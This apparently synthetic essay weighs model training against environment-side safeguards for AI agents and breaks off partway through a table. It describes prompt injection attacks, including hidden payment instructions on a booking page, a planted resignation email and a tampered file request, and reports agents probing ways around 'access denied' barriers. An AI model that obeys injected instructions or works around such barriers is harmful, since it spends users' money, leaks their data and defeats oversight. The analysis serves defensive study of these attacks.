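# Whether the burden of AI safety should fall on the environment or on the model

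## Putting safety in the AI model or in the world it acts in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by opening web pages, running code, sending messages or spending money. The model is the trained neural network that reads input and proposes either text or an action. The environment is everything outside the model that the agent acts on or through, including the tools its software offers (a browser, a payment form, a calendar), the passwords and keys that open accounts, the websites it uses, and the protocols that connect them.

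Agents can cause harm because the model makes a mistake, because the user has bad intentions, or because an outsider has tricked the model. Model-side safeguards change how the model behaves, usually through training, while environment-side safeguards change what the agent can reach or do, whatever its model decides. The large developers use both, but people disagree about which should provide most of the protection. Because the environment belongs to many different parties, they also disagree about who has to do the work.

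### A flight booking and a page with hidden instructions

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest morning flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 12 March, for no more than £200. The software gives the model two tools, a browser and a payment form linked to her saved card. The model proposes a search, the software runs it and returns the text of a comparison site, and the model uses that text to propose the next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is done or a person needs to step in.

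Somebody has posted a hotel review on the comparison site that ends with a note in white letters on a white background. The note tells any AI assistant that the booking requires a £150 "seat deposit", payable at another address. The traveller would never see the note, but the model would, because software that extracts text from a page ignores the styling. It keeps white text and blocks that the page's code marks as not for display. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six hidden instructions. Four of them reached the model looking no different from the collection days. The software left out the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's description, because they were not part of the page's ordinary text.

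This attack is called prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that the attack works because the developer's instructions and text written by strangers go into a single natural-language context, and nothing reliably preserves the boundary between them. The seat deposit example is plausible. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in any significant way, according to its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025). By July 2026, the security firm Zscaler had found websites hiding text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

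Several parties could stop the £150 payment at different points. The comparison site could strip invisible text from reviews before publishing them. It could also offer agents a typed interface, which accepts only named operations with inputs of a fixed form (an airport code, a date), and return flights and prices without reviews. The developer could train the model to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, as OpenAI's research on an "instruction hierarchy" aims to do. The deployer, the company or person that puts the agent to work and chooses its tools and permissions, could cap the payment tool at £200, restrict it to a list of airlines, or make it wait for the traveller's approval. ChatGPT's agent already pauses before a purchase, and users of OpenAI's Atlas browser can have it work without logging in to any site. If all of this fails, the card issuer may still be able to reverse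 the charge.

It is not always obvious whether a safeguard sits in the model or in the world around it. Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), tools, and an environment, meaning only the place where the agent runs and the files and sites it can reach. A harness might include the rule that no expense goes through without the user's confirmation. If that rule is only written in the model's instructions, it works only when the model obeys it, and a good prompt injection may defeat it. But if ordinary code blocks the payment until the user confirms, the rule holds whatever the model proposes. Filters that scan incoming pages for attacks are a mixed case because they sit outside the model but still have to judge language. OpenAI reports that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, since detecting one is as hard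 as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Engineers at Anthropic split the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training has made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents gain more access. Limits on the environment can reduce that damage. In a hypothetical case, a model obeys one in 200 hidden payment instructions and can spend £5,000 on a card, so the expected loss per attack is £25. Capping spending at £200 for the whole task cuts the expected loss to £1 without changing the model. Training alone would have to lower the failure rate to one in 5,000 to match that.

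But the spending limit does not stop bad purchases that fall below it. Suppose the hidden text steers the model towards a £195 flight with a bad connection when a better one costs £120. The payment is under the limit and goes to a real airline, so every check passes. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which an injected apartment listing gets itself recommended over better ones. Spending rules do not prevent either mistake, so the model needs better judgement or the user has to check the result.

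How far that judgement can improve is uncertain. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A few months later, OpenAI compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it has a separate system limit the amount. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

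### Who owns the environment, and who carries the burden

Fixing the environment means different things depending on whose environment it is. The deployer owns the agent's tools, credentials and permissions, and can change them without asking anyone. Third parties, such as the comparison site and the airline, are people and organisations that an agent affects but that neither built nor deployed it. They own their websites, and many of them never asked for visits from agents. Shared infrastructure includes payment networks, web standards, and intermediaries such as Cloudflare, which stand between sites and their visitors and can enforce a rule for many sites at once. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic reasoned that an open protocol lets developers build security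 in once instead of patching it together in each deployment. It also holds that no company can build this kind of infrastructure alone.

A safeguard also creates three separate burdens: building it, complying with it, and bearing the harm when it fails. In the flight example, they fall as follows:

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who builds it | Who must comply | Who bears the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
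| Training against hidden instructions | Model | Model developer | Nobody else | Traveller or card issuer |
| £200 ceiling on payments | Deployer's tools | Deployer | Traveller, who must raise it for a dearer fare | Traveller or card issuer |
| Removing invisible text from reviews | Third party's website | Comparison site | Comparison site, for every new review | Traveller or card issuer |
| An identity check on agents | Shared infrastructure | Standards body or intermediary | Every agent operator and every airline | Airlines and travellers |

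The comparison site would pay to clean its reviews, but most of the benefit would go to other companies' customers. A deployer that caps payments protects its own customers and reputation, so it has a reason to act even if no one requires it to.

Compliance is easy to overlook because it often falls to the user as a series of small tasks. OpenAI advises people to give an agent only the access it needs, read each confirmation carefully, avoid broad instructions, and watch the agent while it works on a sensitive site such as a bank. Each precaution is reasonable, but together they use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. If the traveller clicks "approve" without reading, she still loses £150 despite the safeguard. Anthropic's coding product now offers a mode that lets the user approve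 a whole plan at the start.

### Whether a model can know enough to be safe

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argue that whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model never receives, and that an adversary can withhold them.

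Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, but plenty of honest emails do the same. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has not seen. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Disinformation works the same way, since someone can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. They conclude that safety built into the model will both miss real misuse and refuse innocent requests, and that the main defences belong where attackers use the output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses, which have existed for decades.

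Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences of this kind "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, once anyone can generate a realistic photograph, everyone has to relearn how to judge photographs. They think developers ought morally to bear some of that cost, since developers take the profits, but they see no legal way to make them. They mention only briefly the principle of the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent a given harm at the lowest cost.

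This applies less to the flight than the essay's title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse by the user, and it says the argument holds "less strongly" for problems such as prompt injection. The argument is weaker here because the traveller is not the adversary and the model can see her request. She asked for a flight, and a demand for money at an unfamiliar address does not fit that request.

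*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes another form of the missing-context problem. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The difficulty is that the agent cannot tell whether the approval is real, not that the email contains an instruction. The paper builds an informal impossibility argument from this. An attacker can assert any fact that would make an action proper, and without independent evidence the agent cannot tell the false assertion from a true one, so a rule that rejects all such assertions will also reject the true ones.

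To test part of this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in a pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not given. Two of Meta's injection detectors, which were given the emails but not the user's request, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. This shows only that the email alone is not enough to tell them apart. But giving a model the request doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, was given the user's read-only request and still sent a reply about half the time.

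The same argument counts against strict environment-side measures. An agent cut off from all outside claims would ignore a genuine approval along with the forged one. The £20 suitcase fee on the airline's own page may be real, and an agent that refuses every payment requested on a web page cannot book the suitcase.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, answered the essay within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He argues that some safety interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. In his view, finding the best place to intervene takes case-by-case judgement, and blanket statements that exclude one or the other do not help.

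The original essay contains some of the evidence for his view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no further context to decide. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted consented. They still regard a blanket refusal to generate nudes as worthwhile, because refusing all nudes does far less harm than refusing all emails. Here the two sides are close, since both weigh the harm of a wrong refusal against the harm of a wrong approval, and the balance differs from task to task.

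No single party has all the relevant facts, which is also a practical reason for more than one safeguard. In the flight example, the model has the request and the page. The traveller knows whether she would accept a deposit, the airline knows whether it charges one, and the card issuer may know that the payee has a history of fraud.

### Infrastructure as a backup for alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mostly about people who misuse a model's output. Agents act for themselves, which gives outsiders new ways to intervene. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with and affect the world. The paper compares this to road safety, where every country supplements driver training with changes to the road, such as traffic lights, roundabouts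 and speed cameras.

Chan, the lead author, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for agent infrastructure as a backup in the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*. Chan considers alignment (training agents to follow human preferences and instructions) necessary but expects it to fall short. Training may not carry over to situations the developers did not foresee, and companies under competitive pressure may release systems before they are safe enough. Even then, an agent trying to scam someone has to reach that person and get money transferred, so it would have no effect if everyone refused to deal with it.

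That last step is demanding because a scammer needs only a few victims. Refusal has to be nearly universal to protect the people most at risk. Chan treats enforcement as an open question and suggests that websites could use anti-bot software to turn away agents without a valid ID.

Chan and colleagues sort the infrastructure by three functions:

- Attribution connects an agent and its actions to someone who can answer for them. It includes binding an agent to a legal identity, certifying facts about it (which tools it can use, say), and giving each running agent an ID. An airline could learn that a real person stands behind a booking without learning who she is.
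- Interaction covers the rules and channels through which agents deal with others. A website could run a separate entrance for agents and close it during an attack while human customers carry on as before. An oversight layer flags doubtful actions so that a person or a trusted program can reject them. Shared protocols would let agents communicate, and commitment devices such as escrow would hold them to agreements.
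- Response deals with harm after it starts, through incident reports and through rollbacks, which void or undo an action. Reversing the £150 deposit would be a rollback.

These tools depend on other people to different degrees. Oversight layers and rollbacks help with malfunctioning agents even if few organisations adopt them. An ID is useful only where the other party recognises it, and a communication protocol needs both ends to use it. The authors suggest that anyone short of resources might start with the tools that work without wider adoption. But even a rollback can need outside help. A company can restore its own database, but it cannot pull money back from a merchant without help. Merchants have reason to resist because reversible orders make demand harder to predict. The authors note that US law already gives consumers a right to dispute fraudulent card charges, and that governments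 could step in again.

The paper acknowledges several risks. Easy rollbacks create moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes that somebody else will undo, and the burden shifts to whoever runs the rollback system. Certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, now TrustARC, claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them at all, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A poor standard can also become permanent. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, has no way to verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, and networks have since been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol.

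Chan and colleagues describe infrastructure and changes to the agent itself as often complementary. Some security researchers go further and want designers to treat the model as an untrusted component, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes, but they also want work on the model to continue.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have dealt with a version of this question since about 1950. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares their practice with that of AI companies. The engineers practise downstream safety, which means they assess a system in the setting where people will use it. They start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate, work back to the faults that could cause it, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. AI companies practise upstream safety,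 which starts with the general-purpose model. Developers measure its capabilities, have experts attack it, and adjust it in response, mostly without reference to any particular use.

The paper's example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the controls limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Testing the robot by itself would not reveal which control it needs. Similarly, a browsing agent that compares fares while logged out can waste the traveller's time, but the same model with access to her payment card and email account poses many more hazards.

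What counts as a good score also depends on the setting. McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, while attempts to bypass the safeguards of the models they looked at succeeded tens of percent of the time. They do not conclude that the models are unusable. Whether the gap matters depends on the possible consequences of a failure, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

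Engineers also try to avoid single points of failure, and they look for common mode failures, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. If one model reads the comparison site and decides on the payment, that model is a single point of failure. Adding a second copy to check the first does not help much, because text that fools one may well fool the other. A spending limit in ordinary code fails for different reasons, so it is less likely to fail at the same time as the model.

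The engineering approach has its own difficulty with AI because it depends on seeing inside the design, and general-purpose models are opaque, change quickly, and go into products their developers never planned. Analysing a component apart from its use is hard even for simple hardware. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric car motor that could go on each wheel or on an axle. One of them advised on it and found that covering every arrangement took more work than analysing one actual car. So a deployer who wants to assess an agent in its setting needs the model's developer to explain how the model tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues consider a traceable link of this kind between developer and deployer fundamental to deciding who is responsible for what.

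### Four questions for any safeguard

A £200 spending limit enforced in code guarantees that an agent booking a flight can't charge more than that to the card, provided the code is correct and the agent has no other way to get at the money. The limit doesn't guarantee anything about the flight itself. Training the model lowers the chance of a bad payment but doesn't limit its size.

One deployer can impose the ceiling alone, but keeping web pages free of prompt injections requires action from the owner of every site an agent might visit, including owners who have never heard of the problem.

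An account of who bears the burden of AI safety has to include the work of building a safeguard, the difficulty of living with it, and the harm done when it fails. A safeguard that is easy to build can still be hard to live with, and the people harmed by its failure may have had no say in its design.

Safeguards differ in how well they work when only some companies adopt them. A deployer's spending limit protects its customers even if no other company has one. A comparison site that cleans its reviews protects visitors only while they are on that site, and an agent may open a different one next. If only one airline requires agents to show IDs, it may keep out some fraudulent agents, but it will also turn away honest ones whose makers have not adopted the scheme, and their users can book with a competitor.

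## Training browsing agents to resist hidden instructions

Training the model is the only safeguard in the flight example that requires no action by the airline, the comparison site or the traveller. The developer does the work before release, and the agent is then more resistant on every page it opens. Agents released in 2026 follow far fewer hidden instructions than those from early 2025, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

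### How developers train resistance

The basic method is to attack the model while it performs practice tasks during training. For example, a developer asks it to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a hostile instruction, then rewards it for writing the summary and penalises it for obeying the email. Over many such tasks, the model becomes more likely to ignore the planted instructions and complete its task. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version "model hardening". Its researchers fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios, using an automated system to write hostile instructions that targeted sensitive information.

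Finding enough good attacks is the hard part. Human testers (red-teamers) work slowly, and early automated attackers had trouble with injections in particular. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, gives one reason. A test of whether a model will say dangerous things can use one grader for every attempt, because the goal is always much the same. An injection's goal can be anything the user didn't ask for, including a reply in the wrong language, so no single grader covers all the goals. The paper therefore generates the rewards automatically.

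By December 2025 OpenAI had trained an attacker of this kind for the agent in its Atlas browser, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker revises the text and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

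One attack that OpenAI's attacker found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, took it as an instruction and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks its attacker had found and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger version, which trains the attacker and defenders together. The attacker, GPT-Red, earns a reward when it causes a real failure, and the defending models earn one when they resist the attack and finish their assigned task. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6, and it keeps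 GPT-Red in-house.

GPT-Red was much better at this than people. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that neither its training nor its goals had covered, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. It also attacked an agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A product that has passed human testing may therefore still be easy to break.

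Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. In this "instruction hierarchy", the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from a web page or a tool. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the developer a direct injection, and instructions hidden in outside content an indirect injection. The seat-deposit note is an indirect injection, the kind that matters most for a browsing agent.

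The ranking still has to let the agent follow some instructions on a page. If the airline's form says to enter the surname as it appears in the passport, the agent should do so, because that helps with the booking. The model has to work out whether an instruction serves the user's task, which is partly a matter of judgement.

Classifiers, separate models that screen what the agent reads, add another layer of defense. Google runs them on content that reaches Gemini, alongside measures such as removing suspicious links and asking users to confirm actions. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. OpenAI doubts filters because of the attacks they miss, but false alarms are also a problem. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, ten of which contain an injection, and its classifier catches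 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. The classifier stops nine attacks and raises about 100 false alarms. If every alarm halts the task, users will soon want a less sensitive classifier, which will miss more attacks.

### How often attacks still succeed

An attack success rate depends heavily on who is attacking, how many tries they get, and whether they can change the attack after watching it fail.

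Two tests from 2025 used attackers that adapt. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tried Tree of Attacks with Pruning. As SecurityWeek explains, the method generates candidate injections, tests them on the target, discards the weak ones and develops the promising ones until something works. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with a "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines many techniques already known to work.

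OpenAI's main test now uses GPT-Red, which revises its attack after each response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the average over individual attempts for this test. It also reports external results on 1,810 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from contests held earlier in 2026. These attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the model under test. The reported figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, also at 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cover two of OpenAI's other models.

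| Model or product | Test | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Attacks that succeed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Tree of Attacks, email task | Repeated search | Yes | 99.8% | SecurityWeek |
| Gemini 2.5 | Tree of Attacks, email task | Repeated search | Yes | 53.6% | SecurityWeek |
| Claude for Chrome, late 2025 | Best-of-N | Many techniques combined | Yes | 1% | PYMNTS |
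| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per attempt | Yes | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect test | Average per attempt | Yes | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per attempt | Yes | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | No | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | No | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | No | 5.5% | The Decoder |
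| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | No | 2.0% | The Decoder |

These models are at least one release behind the newest. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was again more robust to indirect injection, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In November 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google's figures are much older than the others.

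Attack success rates clearly fell within each test, but comparing them across tests is risky. Claude for Chrome's 1% doesn't show that it was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two faced different attackers. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Progress also looks faster on a developer's own test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate fell by a factor of 18 for GPT-Red's indirect attacks and by a factor of about three for Gray Swan's attacks. Astra's training used the GPT-Red approach, so part of the larger gain may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks. The threefold improvement against outsiders' attacks is still substantial, and it is probably the better guide to how Astra would perform against a new attacker.

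More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to hidden instructions. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna scored lowest on OpenAI's health benchmark for clinicians but was the most resistant to indirect attacks, with an attack success rate of 2.94%. Sol scored highest on the health benchmark and was the least resistant. The differences are small, but they suggest that resistance depends more on specific training than on general ability.

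No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic says the model improved more on prompt injection than on any of its other agent safety tests. But if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, as many as 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for scenarios where their attacks work, rather than choosing at random.

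### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed eventually if it is repeated. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

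| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Astra's improvement adds a lot of protection against an attacker with ten tries but much less against one with a thousand. On the open web, a thousand tries can take little effort, because an attacker who plants one note on a popular comparison site gets a new attempt each time somebody's agent reads it.

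The formula overstates the danger when some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a 1% average comes from 100 scenarios, one where the attack always works and 99 where it never does. An attacker who faces one of the 99 will fail however often they try.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows a milder version of this. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts at that rate were independent, eight of them would have a 79% chance of at least one success. In the test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, so many of the later attempts must have been aimed at scenarios where the model was fairly resistant. With safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

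A success rate measured with fixed attacks is a poor guide to how often an attacker who learns from failed attempts will succeed. The tree search used on Gemini, for example, keeps whatever nearly worked and builds on it, so its fiftieth attempt is more likely to succeed than its first.

Independence fails again when many people use the same model. Suppose 100 travellers' agents read the same hidden note, and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. If their failures are independent, one traveller loses her £150 on average, and it would be very unusual for ten to lose it. But the agents share a model and read the same text, so they may tend to fail together. In the extreme case, 99 notes out of 100 fool no agents and the other one fools all 100. The average loss per note is the same, but a card issuer or an airline has to deal with 100 losses at once.

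### Whether training can ever solve the problem

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own safety rules). The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

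The paper predates Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show that those models would do as badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards adaptive testing, which addresses part of the criticism. But the result is a good reason to discount any low figure that comes only from fixed attacks, including the Gray Swan figures above.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It wrote that the nature of the attack makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", and that it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. The Decoder contrasted this with Opus 5's test result of zero failures, and its headline suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. One such test doesn't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI's claim concerns attacks that nobody has written yet.

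The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was similarly doubtful that month. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, so the centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. It advised organisations to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage one can do.

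Some attacks will also stay hard to resist even with better training. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued, a model can't tell a forged approval from a genuine one if nothing in its input distinguishes them.

### The cost of a more cautious agent

The easiest way to make an agent resist injections is to have it do less, for example by never opening email. OpenAI says a model lacks "useful robustness" if it is harder to attack only because it refuses more or has become less capable. The defenders in GPT-Red's training therefore earn the reward only if they finish their original task. OpenAI also checked general abilities and unnecessary refusals after the training and found that neither had worsened. Google DeepMind likewise found that hardening Gemini did not significantly affect its performance on normal tasks.

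So training can improve security without making the model noticeably worse at its job. But security still depends heavily on how much freedom the agent has. Opus 4.6, which failed so often with a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with the same training and no extra safeguards. The deployer decides where the agent works and what it can access, and those decisions affected the result more than a year of improvements to the model might have.

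Developers can also limit an agent's freedom through its instructions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that specifies when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. These tests cover an agent's own mistakes as well as outside interference, so they don't directly measure resistance to prompt injection.

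| Outcome in simulated workplaces | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Giving the older model the policy reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as switching to the newer model did. With Astra the policy made less difference, and it did nothing to reduce data leaks. A better-trained model could perhaps ask for confirmation less often, which would help users even if it resisted attacks at the same rate.

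### Where training works well and where it stops

The best argument for training is that it works on the web as it exists. A trained agent can visit sites whose owners have done nothing about hidden text. A developer doesn't have to wait for a standards body to agree on a solution, and the training protects its users from the day the model is released.

Training also covers situations that nobody could write a sensible rule for in advance. In one of OpenAI's tests, a browsing agent came across a message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information, promise future favours and approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. A rule against reading message boards would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from a lot of useful advice.

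A well-trained model also makes other safeguards work better. OpenAI tested what its agents do after meeting a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. The test used mostly low-stakes situations and left out the extra controls that would have stopped many of these attempts. Even so, a deployer's limits are more likely to hold if the agent isn't constantly trying to get around them.

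The developer pays for most of this, at no cost to the website owner. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product). It also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misbehaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It seems fair for the developer to bear this burden, since it profits from selling the agent and is in the best position to change the model.

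The developer can't guarantee that a trained model will resist every attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of direct injection, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". Its success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. GPT-5.1 had this weakness before anyone at OpenAI knew to test for it, and the older tests would not have revealed it. OpenAI has since brought the success rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so even a known attack still works sometimes. A £200 spending limit holds even against undiscovered attacks, and CaMeL, a design that checks an agent's actions with ordinary code, tries to extend that kind of protection beyond payments.

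Training also protects only the people whose agents run the trained model. Even among OpenAI's own models, indirect attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. Other companies' agents don't benefit from OpenAI's work unless those companies do similar training, and an attacker can choose a model with no such training. An airline that receives a booking request usually can't tell which model sent it, so it can't rely on any particular model's training.

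## CaMeL, a design that checks an agent's actions with ordinary code

Software can enforce a £200 payment limit by comparing two numbers, but it is harder to check whether sending a file is safe, because that depends on what the file contains, who will receive it, and whether the user or a stranger chose the recipient. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", lets ordinary code check these factors by recording where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

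CaMeL wraps an existing model in new software and changes only what the deployer owns, so the model's developer doesn't have to retrain anything and websites can stay as they are.

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the pattern splits the agent's work between two models. One reads only the user's request, plans the task and uses the tools. The other has no tools and reads the emails, files and web pages, so any instructions hidden in them reach only a model that can't act on them.

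### Sending Bob a file

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the file he asked for in his last email, at the address he gives there. The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, something like this:

```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name    = extract("file Bob wants", email, type=FileName)
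address = extract("address Bob gives", email, type=EmailAddress)
file    = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

Each `extract` line calls the second model, which reads the email and returns one value. A program called the interpreter runs the lines in order and stores the results without showing them to the planning model.

The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, one recording its sources and the other recording who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value inherits the sources of whatever the program derived it from, so `address` is still labeled as coming from an email even though a model extracted it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

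In this example, the policy always allows the agent to read email. It allows the agent to send a file only if the recipient has permission to read it and the recipient's address either came from the user or is on the user's list of known addresses.

Now suppose an attacker has tampered with Bob's email. It still asks for the budget, but it also tells AI assistants to forward the user's last ten invoices, and it gives the attacker's address in place of Bob's.

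| Line of the program | Bob's real email | Tampered email | Source on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Q3 budget | Q3 budget | Bob's email |
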